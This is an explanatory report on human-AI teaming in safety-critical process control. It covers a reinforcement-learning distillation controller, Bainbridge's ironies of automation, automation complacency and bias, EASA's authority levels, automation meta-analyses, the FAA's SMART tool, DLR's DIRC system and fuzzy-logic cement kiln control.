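# Human-AI teaming and the automation of skilled operator judgement in safety-critical control

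## Skilled operators, control systems and the terms used here

In safety-critical control, human-AI teaming means that trained operators and AI systems share real-time decisions about a process that can injure people or wreck equipment when it goes wrong. The settings include chemical plants, waste incinerators, power-grid control rooms and air traffic control. Operators run the process or direct the traffic. Conventional automation took over many of their routine decisions long ago. AI systems now make some of the decisions that operators kept because nobody could automate them well.

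One such decision came up about every 15 minutes at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation tower, which separates liquids by their boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-press article sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, operators kept resetting two valves. They were trying to keep the liquid level in the tower steady and use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the product within specification. An AI system took over the valves in 2022.

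### What the operator knows

Resetting the two valves is difficult because the aims conflict and the conditions shift. Yokogawa (2022), announcing the trial with JSR, which then owned the plant, explained that the two substances in the tower boil at similar temperatures, and that rain or snow could upset the control by suddenly changing the air temperature. An operator who sees rain coming has to judge how far the tower will cool, how much waste heat it can still use, and how much drift in the level is tolerable in the meantime.

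Much of the skill is anticipation. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) cited studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made the fewest possible actions, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to its new value, whereas with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Experts can act on a prediction instead of waiting to see the effect of each action and then correcting it, as beginners do. They also keep a running mental picture of the process, made up more of predictions and decisions they will need later than of raw readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

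Little of this is written down. A JSR manager said that manual control of the tower relies on operators' experience. No plant's written procedures can cover every possibility, so operators fill the gaps. This is a large part of why the job stayed manual. The rest of the reason is what the automatic layers beneath the operator can and cannot do.

### The layers of a control system

The lowest layer is the feedback loop. It measures one quantity, such as a level or a temperature, compares it with a target (the set value) and moves a valve to close the gap. The standard method is PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the gap between target and measurement at a given moment, the controller's output is

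output = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (the sum of *e* over time) + K₃ × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. The first term reacts to the size of the gap, the second builds up while a gap persists, and the third responds to how fast the gap is growing or shrinking. A PID loop works well when one thing disturbs the process at a time. According to Yokogawa, it handles multiple outside disturbances (weather, changes in the raw material) and frequent changes of target poorly, and these are largely the conditions in the tower.

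Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new set values to the PID loops in real time, which lets a plant run closer to its limits. It depends on the model staying accurate. According to Yokogawa, APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the material's composition and changes in the machinery. Yokogawa sells the AI alternative, so it has a reason to emphasise these weaknesses, but its examples are specific enough for an engineer to check.

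All of this runs on the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that collects the measurements, executes the loops and provides the operators' screens. The DCS also raises alarms to alert operators when a reading is outside its normal range. A feedback loop can hide a developing fault from these alarms by compensating for it, until the fault becomes too large.

Interlocks and emergency shutdown systems act whether or not anyone is paying attention. An interlock is an independent automatic safeguard that forces a safe state when a limit is passed, for instance by closing a fuel valve, or blocks a start-up until the right conditions hold. The operator supervises the control loops alongside these safeguards, choosing set values, moving some valves directly and deciding what an alarm means. Yokogawa says that experienced operators have to suspend PID and APC and change settings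 by hand when the weather changes.

An AI controller is usually added to this stack without replacing any of it. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), a trade publication, describes Yokogawa's version as a separate computer station that sits at or just below the plant's operations-management level and exchanges data with the DCS. At Yokkaichi, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

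### Three routes to automating the judgement

The oldest way to automate operators' judgement is to interview experienced operators and turn their answers into rules, such as "if the temperature falls this fast, close the valve that far". Rules suit decisions that people can specify completely. Bainbridge observed that a computer can make such decisions more quickly than a person and take more factors into account. Rules fail when the expert could not put a cue into words, or when two rules conflict and nobody asked which takes priority. But an engineer can read the rules afterwards and find the mistake.

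Imitation learning trains a system to act as operators do, using recorded demonstrations rather than interviews. Each demonstration pairs what the operator could see with what the operator then did. NTT Communications' *AI Solution to Assist the Operations of Complex Chemical Plants*, a company account from December 2022, shows why a plant might choose this method. NTT first tried to model a reactor from its operating data, but failed because the processes inside it were too complex. It then modelled the operators. The company reports that the model matched their actions very closely, but concedes that a copy of human work can hardly control the plant better than the humans did. Such a model also copies the operators' bad habits, and it has little to guide it in situations that the records do not contain.

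In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error instead of copying the operator. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as a steady level and low steam use. Over many trials it settles on a way of acting, or policy, that earns a high reward. The tower's controller learned this way. Reinforcement learning can in principle find a better policy than any operator has used, but the result depends on the simulator and the reward. If the simulator models the tower wrongly, the system learns a policy that suits the model rather than the real tower. If the reward leaves out something that operators looked after without mentioning it, the system isn't trained to look after it. A good enough simulator is not always available, as NTT's abandoned reactor model shows.

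This report covers all three routes. Depending on the route, a reviewer has to look for errors caused by missing rules, thin or flawed records, or differences between the simulator and the plant. The route does not determine how much authority the system gets. A learned controller may work in advisory mode, where it recommends a setting and a person decides whether to use it, or in closed-loop control, where its outputs act on the process without a person approving each one.

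### Whether a tool can be a teammate

The term "human-AI teaming" is disputed. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies, writing mainly about military uses, defined a human-AI team broadly as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book, he asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers words such as "supertool" and "tele-bot", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. He also draws on the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who set out ten challenges in making a machine work as a teammate, including making it predictable and able to negotiate about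 goals. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, with J. C. R. Licklider's idea of a partnership between people and computers on one side and Douglas Engelbart's human-controlled tools on the other.

The committee granted that the objection had merit but kept the word. Its main reason was interdependence. An AI system with some autonomy has a role to coordinate with the roles of others, whereas a soldier's helmet or map does not. The committee answered the complaint that a team consists of people by pointing out that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that search dogs and drones both had roles in the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida. It also rejected the assumption that teammates must be equals in ability, responsibility or authority. The literature it reviewed generally puts the human in charge.

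This reply establishes that a machine *could* count as a team member. It is a weaker answer to Shneiderman's worry about what the word leads users to expect, and the committee itself said that current AI systems fell substantially short of an effective teammate. The tower controller would probably not meet one criterion the committee quotes from NASA work, two-way communication about goals and rationale. Engineers limited it with rules and operators could stop it, but neither published account describes any discussion between it and the operators. Researchers have not settled the question since. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) is a set of essays on it, *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" as an alternative, and according to *What's in a Name?* (2026), use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence about the term. In process control, it seems safest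 to read "teaming" as a name for how people and machines divide the work, without any claim about what the machine is.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's output or leaving it in control. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the operator's self-confidence. An operator who trusts a controller may still leave it off if switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

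Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

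The terms for misuse are easy to confuse, so suppose the tower has an AI system in advisory mode. It has been right for months, and the operator on shift trusts it, meaning that she expects it to be right today. She relies on it when she enters the valve setting it recommends, which is reasonable so far. Then a level sensor drifts, the next recommendation is wrong, and she enters it too. This is over-reliance, and the valve log would not show its cause. She may not have checked the second level gauge, because for months there had been no need. This is *automation complacency*, which means checking a usually reliable system too little to notice its failures. Or she may have seen that the gauge contradicted the recommendation and followed the recommendation anyway. This is *automation bias*, which means giving the system's advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. Over-reliance can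 also occur without trust. For example, a colleague who thinks poorly of the system might enter the same wrong setting because three alarms are sounding and he has no time to work out his own.

Complacency and automation bias are harder to tell apart when the system gives no warning of a problem. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, treat wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as a sign of complacency. But automation bias can also cover missed problems, when a person takes the lack of a warning as evidence that all is well. In the tower example, the useful question is still whether the operator looked, because a second gauge with a louder alarm might help someone who did not look but would do little for someone who looked and deferred to the system.

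### Bainbridge's argument

Complacency and bias concern an operator who is monitoring automation. Bainbridge asked what happens to that operator's ability to deal with a fault, and her five-page paper is still the starting point for the subject. It covers the classic arrangement, in which automation runs the plant and an operator takes over when conditions become abnormal.

1. Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to automate the operator away, but they leave behind whatever they cannot think how to automate. The leftovers are an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support.
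2. The main leftovers are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. A takeover tends to come when something is wrong with the process, so it calls for *more* skill than normal running does.
3. Manual skill fades without use, the fine judgement of timing and amount especially. A former expert who has only been monitoring may set the process swinging, and will then find it hard to tell a fault in the plant from a misjudgement of their own.
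4. Knowledge of the process fades too. People build it by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were living off skills from their manual years, which their successors would never have.
5. An operator who was not controlling the process lacks the running picture of its present state. Someone who must act at once has to act on very little information.
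6. Monitoring does not make up for any of this. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

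The premises are not equally well supported. Experiments already supported the effects of practice and the limits of vigilance in 1983, while the point about later generations was a worry about the future. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist. Bainbridge herself acknowledged limits to the argument, noting that nobody needs to take over where the plant can shut itself down simply and cheaply, and that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. She gave no estimate of how many upsets good automation prevents, so her conclusion is compatible with an automated plant being safer overall but worse at handling the upsets that remain.

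Learned controllers change the first premise by taking over some of the work that earlier designers had to leave to operators, which also takes away some of the operators' practice. The tower's operators had been making one adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 96 a day between them. Yokogawa says that ending this round-the-clock work improves safety by reducing operators' workload and preventing errors, and it may well do so. But the fallback at Yokkaichi is to switch off the AI and return to conventional operation, which at this tower relied on an operator who knew how to set the valves.

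## Choosing which decisions to automate and how much authority to give

Before automating skilled judgement, a plant needs a list of the judgements its operators make. A job description is too general for this, because a phrase such as "runs the distillation section" covers dozens of separate decisions, including how far to open a valve before rain arrives, whether an alarm means a fault or a bad sensor, when to send someone outside to look, and whether to restart after a shutdown. Each entry should name the decision, what prompts it and what the operator can do in response. The choice to automate should be made for each decision rather than for the tower as a whole, because some decisions will suit closed-loop control and others will not suit automation at all.

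### Five questions about each decision

Automating a frequent decision saves more work than automating a rare one, and there are more examples to learn from. The tower operators at Yokkaichi reset their valves about 35,000 times a year, while a restart after an emergency shutdown might happen once a year. But frequent decisions also keep operators in practice, and automating them takes that practice away.

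Advice from an automated system is useful only if the operator has time to judge it. With fifteen minutes, an operator can compare a suggested valve setting with the trends on the screen. With three seconds, the operator can only press "accept", so the system is effectively making the decision. When a decision must be that fast, the options are to automate the action with a good safeguard or leave it unautomated.

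*Can someone reverse a wrong action?* Almost any valve can be moved back, so the useful test is whether the correction would come in time:

time to notice + time to correct + time for the process to respond < time until harm

Suppose an operator checks the level every 20 minutes and needs 2 minutes to reset the valve, after which the level takes 10 minutes to recover. Correcting a bad setting could then take up to 32 minutes. If a bad setting can push the level past its limit in 25 minutes, the operator cannot be relied on to prevent that, even if the valve is easy to reset.

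*Do the data record what the operator used?* Operators also rely on cues that may not be recorded, such as the sound of a pump, a call from the loading bay or the colour of the sky. If a decision depends on one of these, a system trained on the plant's records will instead learn from whichever recorded signals happened to vary with it. A simple check is to show an experienced operator only the recorded signals from a past shift and ask for the decision. Anything the operator asks for that isn't in the records is a gap in the data.

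How much authority to give an AI system over a decision depends partly on whether an independent safeguard protects against its errors. An interlock that reads the same level sensor as the AI system is not independent of that sensor's faults. The safeguard also has to cover the harm that a wrong decision could cause. For example, one that closes a fuel valve at high pressure does not stop a batch from drifting out of specification.

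These answers should not be added up into a score, because a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Missing cues are a reason not to learn from the records, even if the decision comes up every minute. If nobody can reverse a wrong action in time and there is no safeguard behind it, that is a reason not to use closed-loop control, however much labour it would save.

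In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests asking what decision a system may influence, what it should *not* be used for, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA also says a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on unverified outputs in a safety-related activity, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) still describes defining clear roles for people and AI as a critical challenge for power grids, railways and air traffic management.

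### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

Once a decision is on the list, "automate it or not" is still too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages that follow the way people process information:

1. gathering information, such as reading the sensors;
2. analysing it, for instance by predicting where the level is heading;
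3. choosing an action;
4. carrying the action out.

In the four-stage model, automation can take over each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. A plant might automate the first two stages fully and leave the third to the operator, or let the operator choose and have the machine carry the choice out. Earlier researchers had used a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's, from 1978, had ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. At levels in between, the machine offers options or acts unless a person vetoes.

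Designers using the model choose a profile by first considering how it would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then weigh how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. They put people first because automation, in the paper's words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

With the tower valves, for example, suppose rain is coming and the level sensor has begun to drift, so it reads slightly high.

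With automated *analysis*, the system forecasts the liquid level for the next half hour and leaves the operator to work out the valve setting. The forecast is wrong because the sensor is wrong, but while working out the setting, the operator may notice that the level, flow and steam use are inconsistent.

In *advisory mode* the system also recommends a setting. The operator can reject it and so formally has the same authority as before, but no longer needs to work out the setting. To catch a wrong recommendation, the operator must choose to work it out anyway, as a check, with a plausible answer already on the screen.

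Under *closed-loop control*, the system moves the valves itself. If it makes an error, it repeats it at every adjustment until an operator notices, the resulting drift sets off an alarm, or an interlock trips. The operator can stop the system at any time, but must first notice a reason to do so.

In a variant between the last two, the system announces a setting and applies it after two minutes unless the operator objects. This is closer to closed-loop control than to advice, although it can look like advice on a screen. If the operator is busy with something else and doesn't respond, the system applies the setting anyway.

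The profile can also change during operation. *What to Automate* (2013), which follows the four-stage model in separating the type of automation from its level, attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency and safety to designers who fix both in advance. A tower controller might run closed-loop on a dry night and switch to advising the operator when a storm arrives. This keeps the operator involved where the model is weakest, but it also hands them control just as the work gets harder.

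### EASA's levels

EASA, the EU aviation regulator, built its own classification on the four stages. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sorts AI systems into levels by how authority is split between the system and the "end user", such as a pilot or controller. A party has authority if it can make decisions without the other's approval. EASA wrote the levels for aviation, so the last column below applies them to the tower by analogy.

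| Level | What the AI system does | End user's authority | The tower's valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full | It forecasts the level |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the decision | Full | It recommends a setting and the operator enters it |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with the end user directing its decisions | Full | It moves the valves while the operator can check and stop each move |
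| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | It runs the valves, and it and the operator redivide the work as conditions change |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can override it when needed for safety | Limited, upon alerting | It runs the valves and the operator steps in when alerted |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | It runs the valves with no operator involved |

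EASA calls Level 1 assistance, Level 2 human-AI teaming and Level 3 advanced automation. Its September 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 for automated information work that has no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, would extend the guidance to Level 3.

Some of the boundaries between levels are unclear. The 2024 text places a system at 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action that a person chose, yet a note on the same boundary allows some automatic action at Level 1. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. A system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches. The level is fixed, so a tower control system that switched between advice and closed-loop control would count as closed-loop even on days when it only advised.

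A system's level also does not measure how much harm a mistake could do. EASA grades criticality separately, and a Level 1 system that advises on a dangerous decision may need more scrutiny than a Level 2 system that handles a trivial one.

In a control room, the hardest levels to tell apart are probably 2 and 3. Level 2 requires that the end user can intervene in every decision or action, so the classification should depend on what the operator has time to do. If the tower's operator has a stop button but also has six other units to watch, and looks at the valves only when an alarm sounds, the arrangement works like 3A, regardless of its label in the design documents.

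### What happens to performance as automation increases

Choosing a level of automation is hard because more automation does not improve every outcome. The most cited evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant a later stage, a higher level within a stage, or both. The tasks came from fields such as process control and aviation.

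Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rank orders. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and computed Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of +1 means that results improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they worsened with every step. The team then averaged the tau values across experiments.

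While the automation worked, people performed the main task better with more of it (average tau +0.51, 16 studies). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34, nine studies). Situation awareness also fell with more automation (−0.29, 11 studies), although two of the 11 studies found the opposite. Reported workload tended to drop (−0.24, 12 studies), though this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

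The most important finding for choosing a level is that the harm sets in mainly when automation moves from analysing the situation to choosing or carrying out actions. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of automation, the routine benefit rose to +0.68 and the effect on performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team suggests that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, much as people remember an answer they worked out better than one they were given. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern. They found no safe middle level below which automation improves routine performance without harming performance after a breakdown.

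The −0.90 should be read cautiously because, judging by the study-by-study results, it seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The other four do not appear to have measured a return to manual control. Tau also reflects only the order of the conditions, not the size of the differences between them. An experiment with two conditions can only score +1, 0 or −1, so a small but statistically significant loss counts as much as a very large one. All but four of the 18 studies used students as participants. The pattern did not seem to differ in the three studies that used experts, but three studies are too few to show much about operators with 20 years' experience at one plant.

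Other experiments support the same conclusion. In a simulated flying task reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with this division of work than under full automation. In a robotic-arm experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, routine performance improved and workload dropped as automation increased, but situation awareness got worse. These trade-offs were among the clearest in the 18 studies.

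The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that situation awareness deteriorates under automation when drivers take up other tasks. Highly automated driving allows this, whereas adaptive cruise control still requires drivers to watch the road. This suggests that some of the loss comes from what people do with their freed attention, which a control room can influence through staffing and duties. Vasta and Biondi (2025), introducing their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still described earlier findings as mixed. Some studies had found that partial automation left workload at a poor level, and others that it was about the same as in manual driving.

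Researchers also disagree about whether results like these can guide design at all. The human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned the usefulness of levels of automation, partly because individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from the whole, so nobody can deduce from experiments on levels how a real control room will perform. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from the findings.

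Their objection is strong for a chemical plant, where an upset involves several people, dozens of alarms and equipment that interacts. It shows that the 18 studies cannot establish the size of the trade-off there, though the trade-off may still exist. Design papers often overlook this limitation. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs". A plant would do better to test the trade-off on its own operators by making the automation fail in a simulator at each degree of authority under consideration.

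### Two choices in air traffic control

Two recent air traffic projects came down on different sides of the line between advising and acting.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose an advisory role for its SMART platform (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which began limited operations around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and schedules. The FAA told MeriTalk that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, that FAA staff review every recommendation, and that local leadership at each facility can accept or decline each one. This would be Level 1B in EASA's terms.

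The decision suits that treatment because SMART plans hours, days or weeks ahead, which gives a reviewer time to think and often to change a bad plan before the aircraft leaves. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, which adds a separate layer of protection. The tool's aim is also modest. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

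SMART still crosses the boundary identified in the meta-analysis, because it makes forecasts and also proposes actions. Reviewers who mostly approve ready-made routes may get less practice at planning them. Having two reviews is also a risk, since a local manager may assume that the specialists in Washington have already done the checking.

The controllers' union, NATCA, said in a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. Airlines were more involved. Delta's chief executive said his company was "actively engaged in the development process", according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Individual controllers may still have taken part, and the people who review SMART's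 output are mostly traffic planners and managers. But controllers have to work the traffic that the plans produce, and they know which plans tend to fail. Under EASA's guidance, applicants would involve representatives of the end users from planning through to approval.

The FAA has since moved quickly, announcing on 10 November that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. Lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington rollout, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), and *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that their concerns were about testing and oversight. The union again said that it had not been involved, this time to the magazine *Flying*, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026). *What is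 the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis) reports that, according to officials, phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion, and a dedicated centre reviews recommendations around the clock.

The FAA's evidence so far covers about 180 flights that it rerouted with SMART's help. According to Davis, the new routes saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These are the agency's own figures, and they cover only flights that it rerouted. To judge whether the human review has any effect, one would also need to know how many recommendations the reviewers turned down, and why.

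Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, gave more authority to a system it developed in LOKI, a four-year project that produced AI for both pilots and controllers. The pilots' system, IPAS, only advises, for instance on where to divert in an emergency. The controllers' system, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), carries out selected air traffic control tasks by itself and coordinates with a human controller on who does what as the work goes on, which puts it near EASA's Level 2B. DIRC differs from both shared control, in which a person and a machine steer together, and traded control, in which they hand the whole task back and forth. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates these two options for cars.

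DLR says that in simulations, human controllers paired with DIRC handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum workload for a sector, the block of airspace that a control team manages. This is a best-case figure, and the Military Aerospace article that reports it, *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, doesn't give the number of controllers tested or any results for when DIRC fails.

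A gain of this kind would be expected from the meta-analysis for routine conditions, but the extra traffic makes it harder to fall back on the human controller. If SMART goes down, planners lose a forecast and go back to their older tools. But suppose a sector's limit is 20 aircraft and the pair is handling 25 when DIRC fails. The human controller now has five more aircraft than the limit allows for one team, including some that DIRC had just been handling. Before anyone uses the 25% gain to add flights, DLR or a future user would need to switch DIRC off at peak traffic in the simulator and see whether the controller can cope, or how quickly neighbouring sectors can take the excess.

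## Recording how skilled operators decide

Once a plant has chosen a decision to automate, it has to find out how its operators make that decision. It can interview them about past incidents, collect their manual actions from the control system's logs, or watch them handle staged cases in a simulator. Each method leaves out different parts of how operators decide.

### Interviews, logs and staged demonstrations

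An operator who is asked how they run the butadiene tower may well recite the training manual. The critical decision method avoids this by asking about one real event. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in 1988 while studying fireground commanders for the US Army. Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes how the interviewer picks a non-routine incident that called for expertise and works back through it with a set of prompts. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, by Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), these prompts cover the cues that mattered, the distinctions the expert could perceive, and whether the situation seemed typical. At the tower, an interviewer might choose the night a storm nearly pushed the product out of specification, and ask what the operator noticed first.

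Interviews can uncover cues that no instrument records. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* used the method with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria and identified 41 cues, some of them emotive. But interviews record quantities poorly, since an operator may only remember closing a valve "a bit". Operators may also be unable to explain adjustments they made without thinking. Because the method concentrates on unusual events, it also misses the ordinary adjustments that make up most of the work.

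Logs record the exact time and size of every adjustment, but not the reason for it. They also tend to omit decisions to do nothing. If an operator studies the trends for five minutes and rightly leaves the valve alone, the log looks the same as if nobody had been watching.

In a simulator, several operators can face the same storm, and the trainer can add a sensor failure that would be too risky to cause on the real plant. But the recording contains only the cues that the simulator reproduces, and the operators know that their mistakes can't cause a real accident.

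### Rules for cement kilns

Cement kilns were an early test of whether engineers could turn operators' knowledge into a controller. A kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns slowly while a flame at the lower end heats limestone and clay into lumps called clinker, a passage that takes three to four hours. Engineers had tried to control kilns with mathematical models since the mid-1960s, with disappointing results. *Kiln Control* (1980), a UNIDO seminar paper by an engineer at the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, attributes these results to complex heat transfer and the difficulty of measuring conditions in the burning zone, the hottest part of the kiln.

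Operators relied on indirect signs. They looked into the kiln, or at a television picture of it, to see whether the clinker was turning over steadily or sliding jerkily as a solid cake. They watched the load on the drive motor (the torque), which rises as the burning zone gets hotter, and paid more attention to its trend than to its value. They also had samples tested for density and for free lime, lime that has not combined with the other ingredients. Too much free lime means the clinker is underburnt.

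F.L. Smidth wrote the operators' strategy as rules in fuzzy logic instead of using a mathematical model, as Holmblad and Østergaard described in 1982. In fuzzy logic, a reading can be high to any degree between 0 and 1, rather than only high or not high. In *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, Jantzen (1998) traces the idea to an experiment with a rule-controlled steam engine and to a 1972 textbook for kiln operators by Peray and Waddell. The textbook already used terms such as "low", "OK" and "slightly". When every reading is OK, it prescribes no action but warns the operator against overconfidence, and that warning is hard to program as a control rule.

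The rules also drew on interviews. According to Zimmermann (2001), in *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications*, Jensen defined 75 operating conditions in 1976 after thorough discussions with operators. Each condition combined one of five levels of motor load, one of five rates of change in that load and one of three levels of temperature. The first experiments on a kiln followed in 1978, according to *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process*.

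The UNIDO paper gives a simplified version with nine rules. Each cell below is a change in fuel, in litres per hour.

| | Torque rising | Torque steady | Torque falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free lime high | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| Free lime OK | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Free lime low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

In the paper's example, free lime is "high" to degree 0.85 and "OK" to degree 0.07, while torque is "steady" to degree 0.75 and "falling" to degree 0.08. Each rule counts only as much as the weaker of its two conditions:

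- high and steady: 0.75 × 150 = 113
- high and falling: 0.08 × 300 = 24
- OK and falling: 0.07 × 150 = 11

The other rules contribute nothing, so the controller adds 148 litres per hour. As the readings change, its output varies gradually instead of jumping from one cell to the next, and an engineer can see which rule contributed most.

UNIDO's paper called the computer "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, though it relieved operators of much dull routine. Later accounts were more favourable, but most came from people with a stake in the product. Ostergaard and Gadeberg's *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (1990), a patent assigned to F.L. Smidth, stated that the system could usually control a kiln 85–90% of the time. Haspel (1992), in *ABB‐LINKman Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert*, counted 42 plants using a rival rule-based product. In a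 more independent check, university researchers Pouliezos, Papadimitriou and Tselentis compared manual control with F.L. Smidth's system on a Greek ferronickel kiln and found substantial energy savings, though they called the results preliminary. World Cement's trade article *High level control in cement production* reports that many companies have returned to this method, fuzzy control, which it calls more robust, after a period of using controllers based on predictive models and machine learning.

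Start-up remained manual for years, although it is when the operator has most to do and the risk of damaging the kiln is considerable. The controller usually took over only once production had reached 70–100% of its normal level. Ostergaard and Gadeberg eventually automated much of start-up, but the operators' strategy for steady running was not enough for starting a cold kiln, and the separate set of rules it needed made the control program about 50% longer.

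Rules from a book or an interview may also differ from what operators do on shift. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance for cement kiln operation* (1990) tested this with five advisory programs based on Peray and Waddell's rules and the researchers' own observations of a kiln. The researchers ran each program on logged plant data and used statistical tests to find which came closest to the operators' actual decisions. This also showed which techniques the operators were using in practice. Any plant with both interviews and logs could run a similar check before relying on either.

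### Learning to Fly

In *Learning to Fly*, an early case of behavioural cloning, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) learned from people's actions alone, without interviewing them. They modified a flight simulator to log what a person did with the controls. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, flying out, making two turns, lining up with the runway, descending and landing.

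*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the design in detail. A flight could produce up to 1,000 control actions, and the full data set held about 90,000. To allow for human reaction time, the log paired each action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, including its speed, altitude and heading. A program called C4.5 then turned the records into decision trees, which are nested if-then tests that end in an action. The team built a separate tree for each of four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight, or 28 trees per pilot.

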